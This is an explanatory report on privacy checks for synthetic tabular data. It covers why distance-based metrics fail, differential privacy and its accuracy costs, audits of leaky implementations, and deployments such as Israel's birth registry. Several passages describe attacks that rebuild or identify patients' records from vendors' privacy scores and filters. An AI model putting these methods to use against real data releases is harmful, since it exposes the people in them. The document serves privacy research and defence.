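| Identical match share | The share of records that exactly match a source record | its share is no higher than the held-out group's |
| Distance to closest record | The distance to the nearest source record | its fifth percentile is no lower than the held-out group's |
| Nearest-neighbour distance ratio | That distance divided by the distance to the second-nearest source record | its fifth percentile is no lower than the held-out group's |

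To find the fifth percentile, the software sorts the distances from smallest to largest and takes the one 5% of the way along. The ratio is meant to protect outliers. A synthetic record among many similar patients has several neighbours at about the same distance, so its ratio is near 1, while one very close to an isolated patient has a ratio near 0.

Some researchers skip the held-out group and report the average distance as a privacy score, with a larger average taken to mean better privacy.

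### Who relies on them

In *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023) reviewed the public material of twelve synthetic data companies. Nine used at least one of the three metrics. The other three used filters, which delete synthetic records that are too close to real ones. Eleven of the twelve claimed their products comply with laws such as the GDPR or HIPAA, although no standard connects a score on these metrics to either law. Ganev worked for one of the twelve, Hazy, at the time. In a later paper on anonymity claims, Ganev and De Cristofaro report that half of the leading vendors rely on such metrics alone.

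Researchers who build generators also use distance checks. The papers that introduced GReaT and TabDDPM, the language model and diffusion methods described earlier, both base their privacy claims on the distance to the closest record.

*Multipurpose synthetic population for policy applications* (Hradec, Craglia and colleagues, 2022), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, relied on similar tests for cancer records. MOSTLY AI, the vendor whose software the Centre used, reports that the generator trained on half a million real records and produced two million "truly anonymous" ones. It quotes the Centre's conclusion that the data passed the privacy tests and "can be shared freely". Distances were not strong enough evidence for that conclusion, because knowing that someone is in a cancer dataset reveals their diagnosis, and a distance check does not test whether anyone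 could infer that they are in it.

### One copy among 10,000

Suppose a hospital trains a generator on 10,000 patients, holds out another 10,000 and releases 10,000 synthetic records with 20 columns of categories. Now suppose that one synthetic record is an exact copy of the hospital's only patient with Fabry disease. With invented but plausible numbers, the check looks like this:

| Columns that differ from the nearest source record | Held-out records | Synthetic records without the copy | Synthetic records with the copy |
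|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 180 | 170 | 170 |
| 2 | 900 | 880 | 880 |
| 3 or more | 8,917 | 8,948 | 8,947 |

The fifth percentile is the 500th smallest distance. In all three groups, fewer than 500 records differ from their closest source record in at most one column, and more than 500 differ in at most two, so the fifth percentile is 2 with or without the copy. The table also passes the identical-match check because it has three matches, the same number as the held-out group. The copy's distance ratio is 0, but one very low ratio moves the fifth percentile by only one place in the sorted list.

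The table could contain many more near-copies and still pass. The hospital could swap in another 326 source records, each with one column changed, before the fifth percentile fell to 1. None would count as an identical match, so only the ratio test might detect them. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, one exposed patient is enough to make the table personal data.

A stricter cut-off would not fix this, because the check compares synthetic records with other people's records. To learn whether the table reveals something about the Fabry patient, the hospital would have to compare it with a table made without him. Ganev and De Cristofaro give an extreme example, a "synthetic" table that is just the held-out records. It passes all three tests because its distances to the training records are the same as the held-out records' distances, yet it publishes half of the real patients.

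The test also fails safe tables. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) points out that where patients naturally resemble one another, synthetic records will lie close to real ones regardless of whose records are in the source data. Even without such clusters, the result is largely chance. Ganev and De Cristofaro drew 1,000 tables from the same formula that had produced their artificial source data. They trained nothing on the source records, so the tables could not leak them. Only 274 passed all three tests. On the distance to the closest record alone, 48% passed, which is about what one would expect, because synthetic and held-out records from the same distribution are equally likely to be closer to the source records.

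A vendor whose table fails can therefore keep generating new ones until one passes. At a pass rate of 27%, this would take fewer than four attempts on average, and the pass would not be evidence of privacy.

### Rebuilding records from the scores

Vendors that rely on these metrics often let customers run them on any table they generate, as proof of compliance. Customers can also add rows to a table, for example to rebalance it. Ganev and De Cristofaro showed that a customer can combine these two features to ask about a particular person.

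An attacker can test whether the Fabry patient was in the source data by running the metrics on a synthetic table, adding his record, and running them again. If the number of identical matches rises, his record was in the source data. This is a membership attack. The attacker can also learn whether he had been in hospital by submitting one version of his record that says he had and one that says he hadn't, and seeing which one matches. In tests on five generators, the membership attack was right every time and took less than a second. Three established membership attacks mostly scored below 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, and some of them ran for more than 100 hours.

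The second attack, ReconSyn, rebuilds records of people the attacker knows nothing about. The attacker generates synthetic tables and picks out the unusual rows. They need the distance from one such row to the nearest source record, but the software reports only summaries of whole tables, so they submit the row together with 100 copies of a common row whose distance they already know. If the common row differs from its nearest source record in 2 columns and the average distance over all 101 rows is 2.03, the unusual row must differ in 5. The attacker then changes one column at a time, keeping any change that reduces the distance, until it reaches 0 and the row is an exact copy of somebody's record.

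ReconSyn recovered between 78% and 100% of the outliers in every combination of generator and dataset. The choice of generator hardly mattered. On a small dataset with six columns, the attack recovered about 79% of all source records even when the generator picked each column's value independently of the others. The records leaked through the scores, which the software calculates directly from the source data. Training the generator with differential privacy therefore did not stop the attack while the scores remained available.

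The attack depends heavily on repeated access. With one synthetic table and one set of scores, it recovered 8% to 17% of the outliers in the six-column dataset, and at most a third of its guesses were right. It recovered nothing from the wider datasets. A hospital that publishes a single table with a single certificate therefore faces little risk from it. Vendors could also hide the scores. Ganev and De Cristofaro object that customers would then have to take compliance on trust, and that a bare pass or fail might still help an attacker find near matches. The first objection is more about marketing than privacy. A hospital could also restrict the checks to staff who are already allowed to see the source records, and it would lose very little by doing so.

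As the six-patient clinic showed, filters can also reveal people, because they leave a gap around each real person's record. Ganev and De Cristofaro used these gaps to find all 108 outliers in data with two numeric columns. They found 84% with three columns and only 1% in twelve hours with four, because the space to search grows quickly with each added column. But an attacker who wants to check for one known person, and can request rows with chosen values, only has to search around that person's record. This worked within seconds on data with more than 100 columns.

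The researchers told two of the main companies about the results and gave them 90 days to respond before publishing. One company stopped offering its filters alongside differentially private training. The other started offering that training and changed its marketing.

### Attacks on tables that had passed

In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) tested whether passing a distance check means that synthetic data protects people from an attacker who never sees the scores. They targeted 100 people with unusual records in each of nine combinations of three generators and three public datasets. The attacks involved training many generators, some with the target's record and some without, as in the membership experiments described earlier.

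In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic table passed all three tests. In the other two, 12% and 0.4% of the tables failed. The attacks still scored at least 0.6 for a sizeable share of the targets in most combinations, and above 0.8 for some. Attacking only unusual people might exaggerate the problem, so Yao and colleagues also attacked all 1,000 source records in one combination. The attacks scored at least 0.6 on 200 people and at least 0.8 on 54 of them, even though every table in that combination had passed the tests.

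Other ways of using the metrics gave no useful warning either. Every table in that combination still passed with the cut-off set anywhere from the smallest distance to the tenth percentile. Where some tables did fail, the attacks worked equally well on the ones that passed. The average distance was no better a guide, because people with the same average distance had attack scores anywhere from 0.5 to nearly 1.

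Distance checks can miss a leak caused by a single rare value. In Adult, the US census dataset, only one person has "Holland-Netherlands" as native country. When CTGAN was trained on data that included this person's record, 92% of the synthetic tables it generated contained that value. When the record was left out, the value never appeared, so anyone who sees it in a table knows that this person was in the source data. A distance check misses this because it gives country the same weight as every other column, and the synthetic rows with the Dutch value weren't the closest to the person's real record.

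Diffusion models did no better. Yao and colleagues trained ten models each of TabDDPM and ClavaDDPM, a diffusion model for linked tables, and all 20 synthetic tables passed the distance-to-closest-record test. On most tables, an attacker with only the synthetic data could identify more than 5% of the members without flagging any non-members. With access to the generator, the attacker could identify more than 20% for all ten TabDDPM models. Each test had only 200 non-members, but chance alone would give only about 0.5% of members a higher attack score than every non-member, so it explains little of these results.

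These attackers knew the type of generator and had plenty of similar data. That affects how often somebody would carry out such an attack, but the metric still gave exposed and well-protected people the same result. Ward and colleagues also found a weak connection between distance scores and attack success in their Synth-MIA benchmark, where the attackers knew nothing about the generator. They used a popular variant of the distance check that measures whether synthetic data lies closer to the source records than to other real ones. Its correlation with the best attack's success was 0.225, which is too large to be chance across so many tables, but the score accounted for only about 5% of the variation in leakage.

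### What the checks are good for

Distance checks need no assumptions about an attacker, don't make the data less accurate, and take almost no time. They also catch gross copying. In one of the experiments described earlier, more than half of the generated chest X-rays were copies of real patients' scans, and a collection like that should fail any sensible distance check. Yao and colleagues accept that the metrics detect the most severe violations.

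Testing synthetic data with attacks doesn't always take much computing. Attacks that train a thousand generators do, but those in Synth-MIA need only the synthetic table and sometimes a set of similar real records. The slowest took 27 seconds on average, and most took less than 3.

Distance is also more useful than the pass mark suggests when applied to one record at a time. Tapre used a distance-based attack to find every record he had exposed in the bank's marketing data, even though the table passed as a whole.

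So a hospital could reasonably run a distance check first and look at the closest matches by hand. Mendelevitch and Lesh caution that an exact match doesn't always mean a high risk, because a table with few columns has few possible rows, and some synthetic rows will match real ones by chance. A match with a common kind of patient can be harmless, but the hospital should stop the release if a record matches the Fabry patient. Even if the check finds nothing, the hospital still has to run the attacks.

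Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has warned that distance metrics alone are "known to be ineffective at protecting all privacy concerns" (quoted by Ganev and De Cristofaro), but the metrics remain in use. Guitart (2026), in *A call for principle-based acceptance of synthetic patients*, proposes how drug regulators should assess artificial patients in clinical trials, and recommends two of the three metrics alongside membership and attribute attacks. He also mentions the 9% limit on disclosure risk that Health Canada and the European Medicines Agency have suggested for some uses. A distance can't show whether a table meets that limit, because nobody has a way to convert the fact that two records differ in two columns into a probability that someone learns something about a patient.

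### What to run instead

The expert panel convened by Pilgram and colleagues agreed that nobody should report similarity metrics on their own as a measure of privacy. It preferred to measure how well an attacker can infer membership or unknown attributes, and several of its recommendations cover how to do that properly.

The panel recommends deciding which columns an attacker could plausibly know. In its simulations, the estimated membership risk tended to fall as the attacker used more columns, so the common assumption that the attacker knows every column can understate the risk. The panel also recommends reporting how far an attack's F1 score improves on that of an attacker who flags everybody. F1 combines the share of flagged people who are members with the share of members that the attack finds. If half of the candidates are members, flagging everybody scores 0.67 without looking at the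 data. The panel wants results for several tables from the same generator, since a single table may show unusually low risk by chance. It could not agree on a limit for the improvement in F1. When asked whether 0.2 was a suitable maximum, the experts settled on "uncertain".

Ward and colleagues propose that anyone checking a table run many attacks and report the most successful one, as their benchmark did, although the result depends on which attacks are included. Tapre tried to turn this approach into an automatic check that would also score each group of patients separately and block a table if any score was too low. The check blocked every table in which he had planted a leak, but it also blocked the safe ones. He rewrote the rules twice, and the final version still blocked a table of real records with no link to the source data on all five of the data splits he had kept for testing.

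Part of the trouble was the number of checks, between 52 and 102 for each table. If a safe table has a 95% chance of passing each check and the checks are independent, it has only a 7% chance of passing 52 of them. Real checks overlap, so the true chance is higher, but anyone who writes such a standard has to decide beforehand how many failures to attribute to chance. Allowing too many would let through a table that exposes one small group of patients.

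## Differential privacy: a guarantee and its cost in accuracy

Attacks and distance checks test a synthetic table only after it exists. If they find nothing, the hospital still can't tell whether the table is safe or the tests were poor. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined in 2006, limits in advance how much the table can reveal about any one person's record. It is a property of the method that makes the table. Adding or removing any one person's record can change the probability of each possible output only by a limited amount. Statisticians can prove that a method has this property without guessing what an attacker will try.

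### The definition and what it allows

Let M be the whole process that turns source records into output. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains one extra record. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

where e is about 2.718. Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At 0 the output would be equally likely with or without the person, so it could reveal nothing about anybody. At 1 it can be up to 2.7 times as likely, and at 10 about 22,000 times. D and D′ can swap places in the formula, so a person's absence is as hard to detect as their presence.

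Delta (δ) allows for rare failures of that limit. Developers usually set it below one divided by the number of people in the data, because a program that published the complete file of one patient, picked at random from 50,000, would satisfy the definition with an epsilon of 0 and a delta of 1 in 50,000, even though it always exposes somebody. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a guide written mostly by Google researchers, includes a formula that would give the hospital a delta of about 1 in 148,000.

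The six-patient clinic's naive Bayes generator does not meet the definition at any epsilon. A synthetic table of six rows contains a Fabry patient about two times in three if patient 6 is in the source records, and never if he isn't. Epsilon limits the first probability to a multiple of the second, and any multiple of zero is zero, so delta would have to be at least about two-thirds.

The same ratio limits what an attacker can learn about membership. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 1% chance that an applicant is in an HIV register, or odds of 1 to 99. Leaving delta aside, the synthetic data can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. With an epsilon of 1, they can rise to 2.7 to 99, or 2.7%. With an epsilon of 10, they can rise to about 22,000 to 99, or 99.6%.

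| Epsilon | Highest possible belief, starting from 1% | Highest possible belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 3 | 17% | 95% |
| 5 | 60% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.6% | over 99.99% |

These are upper limits that hold even against an attacker who knows every other record in the register and exactly how the generator works. Most attackers would fall far short of them. The definition does not limit what someone can infer from general patterns, such as guessing that a neighbour who smokes has bronchitis.

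### Reusing the output, and going back to the records

Once a hospital has trained a generator this way, nothing anyone does with the output weakens the guarantee, as long as they don't go back to the source records. Customers can draw a million rows, train models on them or combine them with other files. The guarantee holds because any later calculation depends on a patient's record only through the output, which would be almost as likely if that record had been left out. Ordinary generators leak more as customers draw more rows.

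Each computation on the source records uses up more of the privacy budget. Under the simplest rule, the epsilons add up, so a hospital that trains a new generator on the same patients every month, with an epsilon of 1 each time, reaches a total of 12 by the end of the year. Comparing a finished synthetic table with the real records also counts, which is why vendors' distance scores could leak records even when the generator itself was private.

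The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Researchers working on tables usually assume that each person has one row, but a patient who comes in every month has 12 a year. If the hospital protects single rows with an epsilon of 1, that patient's protection can be as weak as an epsilon of 12. Ponomareva and colleagues advise protecting everything that belongs to one person. The hospital can merge each patient's rows into one, or limit the number of rows per patient and divide the privacy budget by that number. Relatives cause a milder version of the problem. If a brother and sister share a rare mutation, the epsilon for that fact is 2, not 1.

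### Adding noise to counts

Suppose 412 of the hospital's heart failure patients came back within a month. Adding or removing one patient changes that count by at most 1, so the hospital can hide any one patient by adding random noise of about that size. The usual choice is the Laplace distribution, which produces small errors often and large ones rarely. The chance of an error larger than t is e^(−εt), and the average error is 1/ε. With an epsilon of 1, the noise might be −1.6, and the hospital would publish 410.4. A true count of 411 is about 2.7 times as likely to produce that figure as a true count of 412, which is the largest ratio the definition permits at this epsilon.

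With the same epsilon, 95% of published counts would be within 3 of the truth. That error is trivial for a count of 412 patients but enough to hide the clinic's only Fabry patient. The published Fabry count would be above one-half 70% of the time if he is in the data and 30% if he is not. With an epsilon of 10, the average error is only 0.1 and the count rounds to the correct number 99.3% of the time, so the noise barely hides him.

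The simplest way to make a synthetic table is to count the records with each possible combination of values, add noise to each count, and sample rows in proportion to the noisy counts. This works for a few columns. But a table with 20 columns of five values each has about 95 trillion possible combinations, nearly all of them empty, and the noise would swamp the data from 50,000 patients. Practical methods therefore count combinations within groups of two or three columns, add noise to those counts, fit a distribution to them, and sample rows from it.

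The quality of the synthetic data depends largely on which small tables are measured, because the data cannot reliably reproduce a relationship that nobody measured. A method called AIM chooses the tables one at a time. In each round it looks for the table that its current model reproduces least accurately, allowing for the noise that measuring it would add and for which analyses users care about. Because this choice depends on the real records, it must also be randomized, and it uses part of the privacy budget.

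### Adding noise during training

Developers of neural generators add the noise during training, because there are no counts to add it to. The standard algorithm takes a random batch of records and calculates how each record alone would change the network's parameters. It shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed limit, sums the changes, adds noise in proportion to that limit, and then updates the network. Without the limit, one very unusual patient could change the network much more than anyone else. Each step uses some of the privacy budget, and a program called a privacy accountant tracks the total.

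In a GAN, only the network that classifies records as real or generated uses the source records, so only that network needs the noise. Private training is slow because the software handles each record's effect separately. It also needs larger batches to average out the noise. Ponomareva and colleagues say that fine-tuning a language model this way typically requires data from at least tens of thousands of people.

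### Steering a pretrained model

The third approach, Private Evolution, does not train a model. The idea is that a large pretrained model can already produce something close to the private data but needs guidance to do so often. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (2023) introduced the approach for images, and later work extended it to text.

A hospital that wants synthetic discharge letters would first ask a language model for, say, 1,000 invented ones. On its own computers, the hospital then matches each real letter to the invented letter most like it and counts the matches. It adds noise to the counts, keeps the invented letters with the highest totals and asks the model for variations on them. It repeats this for several rounds, each using part of the privacy budget. A patient with one letter adds only one match per round, which the noise hides. The company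 that runs the model never receives a real letter, so this works with commercial models that the hospital can only query.

The method works badly if the private data is unlike anything the model learned from. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3* (2025) reports that it then falls far behind private training, and proposes using simulators in place of the pretrained model. For tables, *Is API Access to LLMs Useful for Generating Private Synthetic Tabular Data?* (2025) describes a version in which real rows vote for invented rows, but Ponomareva and colleagues report that such early attempts struggled to produce good data. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4* (2026) has since returned to tabular data.

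The guarantee covers only the records used in the voting. If the model's pretraining data already included some of the same patients, the noise in the votes does not protect that earlier data.

### Who pays for the noise

The noise on a count is the same size whether the count is 5,000 or 5, so small groups lose the most accuracy. Suppose the hospital divides its budget equally among 20 small tables. The average error, as a share of the size of the group, would then be:

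| Patients in the group | Total epsilon 0.1 | Total epsilon 1 | Total epsilon 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 500 | 40% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 400% | 40% | 4% |
| 5 | 4,000% | 400% | 40% |

Good methods do better than this by allocating more of the privacy budget to the statistics that matter most, but they can't remove the pattern. Ganev and De Cristofaro note that the US census's differentially private counts were most distorted for small and minority communities, which raised concerns about unfair funding. The method is meant to lose information about outliers. If the noise hides whether the Fabry patient is in the data, researchers can't learn from the data that he exists.

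*Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births* (Hod and Canetti, 2024) cites a proof that no efficient method can produce private records that always keep even every relationship between pairs of columns accurate. The proof concerns the worst possible dataset, and real ones are often easier. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) cites experiments in which public data made the task easier still.

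Synthetic data that resisted Stadler and colleagues' attacks was much less useful, but later comparisons suggest that how much usefulness is lost depends heavily on the method. A 2021 study cited by Ponomareva and colleagues found that methods based on noisy counts beat private GANs, which could not accurately preserve even the distribution of a single column.

Language models are catching up with count-based methods, but unevenly. DP-LLMTGen usually matched the source data's statistics better than the methods it was tested against, but it did better in only 3 of 10 comparisons of prediction models trained on the synthetic data. The study also left out AIM, a count-based method. In another study, AIM did significantly better than the researchers' language model. DP-TBART, a small transformer, beat AIM on two datasets, but its developers had chosen them because many columns depend on one another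 at once, which small tables of counts can't capture. For ordinary tables, noisy counts still seem the better choice.

Accuracy can also suffer before any noise is added, because most count-based methods need numbers grouped into ranges. In the Adult census data, 91% of people have no capital gains, but the column runs up to $100,000. If a developer splits it into 100 equal ranges, all those zeros fall into the range from $0 to $1,000. A generator that reports the middle of each range then gives nine people in ten a capital gain of $500. Ranges that adapt to the data avoid this, but choosing them requires the real records and so uses part of the privacy budget.

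### Software that leaks more than it promises

A proof covers the method on paper, and programmers can make mistakes when they turn it into software. Auditors look for these mistakes by playing the membership game many times on the same generator. Suppose an attack flags 60% of the tables made with the target's record and 5% of those made without it. The ratio is 12, so epsilon must be at least the natural logarithm of 12, about 2.5. If the software promised 1, it has broken the promise. (Auditors also allow for sampling error.)

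Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024), in *What do you want from theory alone?*, audited six implementations of three well-known methods, training 10,000 generators for each experiment. Four of the six leaked because they took the list of possible values, or the minimum and maximum of a column, directly from the source records. Such software might add noise to the number of Fabry patients, but "Fabry" could appear in the output only if somebody in the data had the disease. Attacks that exploited this had an AUC of at least 0.95. A hospital can avoid the fault by supplying the list itself, for example from a public catalogue of diagnoses.

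Other faults were harder to spot. One library reused the same random seed, so its noise was not random. An older version of a popular program added about half the noise it needed, and the audit measured an epsilon of 2.03 instead of the stated 1. The worst case was a GAN from a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its stated epsilon was 0.1, but the audit measured 35.8 because the length of training depended on the exact number of source records. The competition's experts had reviewed the code and missed the fault. It appeared only at low epsilons and when the GAN trained on one record at a time, which is unusual, so it may never have exposed anybody.

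The team told the developers in February 2024. By May, two of the five had replied. One had added a warning for users, and the other's latest version still had both of its faults.

Audits can also miss faults. A test based on the distance to the closest record detected only 7 of the 16 violations that a stronger attack found. Against one generator with a promised epsilon of 4, an attack that used only the synthetic data measured an epsilon of 0, while an attack that could read the generator's parameters measured 3.1. An attack on a published table may find nothing even when the generator behind it leaks almost as much as its guarantee permits. Pilgram and colleagues add in the expert panel's report that Stadler and colleagues had already found leaks beyond the promised limit at an epsilon of 0.1, and could not predict where they would occur. The panel considers correct software especially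 important for differential privacy because people rely on the promise instead of testing the output.

### Where organisations use it

Israel's Ministry of Health published a synthetic version of its birth registry in February 2024, with an epsilon of 9.98. It has 165,915 rows, one for each birth of a single baby in 2014. Its six columns give the month, the mother's age, her number of births so far, the week of pregnancy, and the baby's sex and weight. All columns except sex and month contain ranges. Hod and Canetti, the computer scientists who designed the release with the ministry, chose synthetic data because officials insisted on individual records and rejected a set of noisy statistics.

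The officials then objected to synthetic data too. It had a bad reputation among medical researchers, and they feared that people would call the records fake and accuse the government of hiding something. A requirement that the synthetic rows could be paired one to one with similar real rows eventually reassured them. They also required that no synthetic row be unique, even though a unique row would not have weakened the mathematical guarantee. Hod and Canetti call this "face privacy", meaning that the data looks protected to the public. The published table had to pass accuracy checks on the statistics that users wanted, and because those checks used the real records, they had to be private as well.

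Hod and Canetti admit that an epsilon of 9.98 is high in theory, but say that it falls in the middle of the range of past releases and that research suggests it protects people against realistic attackers. By the formula above, it would let a worst-case attacker go from 1% to 99.5% certainty. Membership in this registry is hardly a secret, since anyone who knows that a woman had a baby in Israel in 2014 knows that she is probably in it. The guarantee matters for details such as the baby's weight, which are usually harmless to reveal but sometimes harmful.

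In 2025, Apple described a system similar to Private Evolution. A language model writes many invented emails, such as an invitation to play tennis, and Apple sends numerical summaries of them to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares the summaries with a few of its owner's recent emails and reports which invented email is closest, with noise added. Apple then writes variations on the emails chosen most often, perhaps replacing tennis with football, and uses the results to test and improve features such as email summaries. The real emails stay on the device, so people don't have to trust Apple with them the way patients have to trust a hospital with its source records.

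Apple's account gives no epsilon, so outsiders can't tell how strong the protection is. *Privacy Loss in Apple’s Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) made a similar complaint about an earlier Apple system. It pointed out that the privacy loss adds up with each report a device sends, so users need to know the number of reports as well as the epsilon for each one. Dwork and Deirdre Mulligan have proposed a public "Epsilon Registry" of such figures.

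The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for its 2020 census, and the British government has also used it for census data. In 2021 Microsoft and the UN's International Organization for Migration released a differentially private synthetic dataset on human trafficking. The worst outcome of that release would be a trafficker recognising a victim. Ganev and De Cristofaro stress that the noise gives people plausible deniability, because even a row that matches a victim exactly could have arisen without her record. They report that epsilon in real deployments mostly falls between 1 and 20, and that about half of the leading synthetic data vendors offer some form of differential privacy.

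### Does the guarantee make data anonymous?

The mathematical definition of differential privacy is very close to the EDPB's comparison of outputs made with and without one person's records. Differential privacy limits how much the two outputs can differ, for every person and every inference. A hospital that could never retrain its generator 50,000 times can instead rely on a proof of that limit, which also covers patients nobody thought to test. Both approaches allow conclusions that would be the same without the person's record.

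The EDPB sets no number for how large a difference is acceptable, and epsilon, the number in the definition of differential privacy, doesn't determine whether a difference is significant. The colleague who wants to know whether patient 6 was in hospital last year might start by putting the chance at 50%. Changing one fact in a record amounts to removing the old version and adding a new one, so the limit on this kind of guess uses twice the epsilon. The colleague's belief could rise to at most 55% at an epsilon of 0.1, 88% at 1, and practical certainty at 10.

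Ganev and De Cristofaro think a properly applied guarantee can reduce the risks of singling out, linkage and inference enough for both the generator and its output to count as anonymous. Ponomareva and colleagues agree, provided the epsilon is suitable and somebody audits the result. They call values under 10 reasonable and values under 1 strong. Google would benefit from this view because it holds a great deal of user data, but the argument is somewhat persuasive even for the higher values. The GDPR does not require zero risk, and the ceilings assume an attacker who may know everything except the one record in question. An attacker with only the synthetic data learned nothing measurable when the generator had an epsilon of 4.

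Sceptics answer that a high epsilon gives up the method's main advantage, a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker knows and whatever attacks people invent later. At an epsilon of 10 the proof rules out almost nothing, so the hospital has to use tests to show that real attackers are weak, like any other vendor. Ganev and De Cristofaro themselves say that no epsilon is generally accepted as safe, and that even a moderate one can leak a lot in tables with few columns and few possible values. The EDPB also expects controllers to allow for future techniques, which is difficult to do with tests against today's attacks.

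The sceptics are right that a guarantee with an epsilon near 10 can't establish anonymity without attack tests. It is still useful evidence, and restricted access would help. If epsilon is well below 1, the guarantee protects whole people and not just rows, and somebody has audited the software, a regulator would have trouble naming an inference that the table makes possible about any one patient. Even then, the hospital has to count every release from the same records, because three tables that are each safe on their own may not be safe together.

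For some datasets, that level of protection makes the results too inaccurate to use. If the keepers of the Austrian register of 60 people with an inherited disease chose an epsilon of 1 and divided it among ten small tables, each count would be off by ten patients on average. The register averages fewer than seven patients for each of Austria's nine states. Raising epsilon to 10 would cut the average error to one patient and make the tables usable, but the guarantee would no longer rule out an attacker becoming almost certain that a particular person has the disease.
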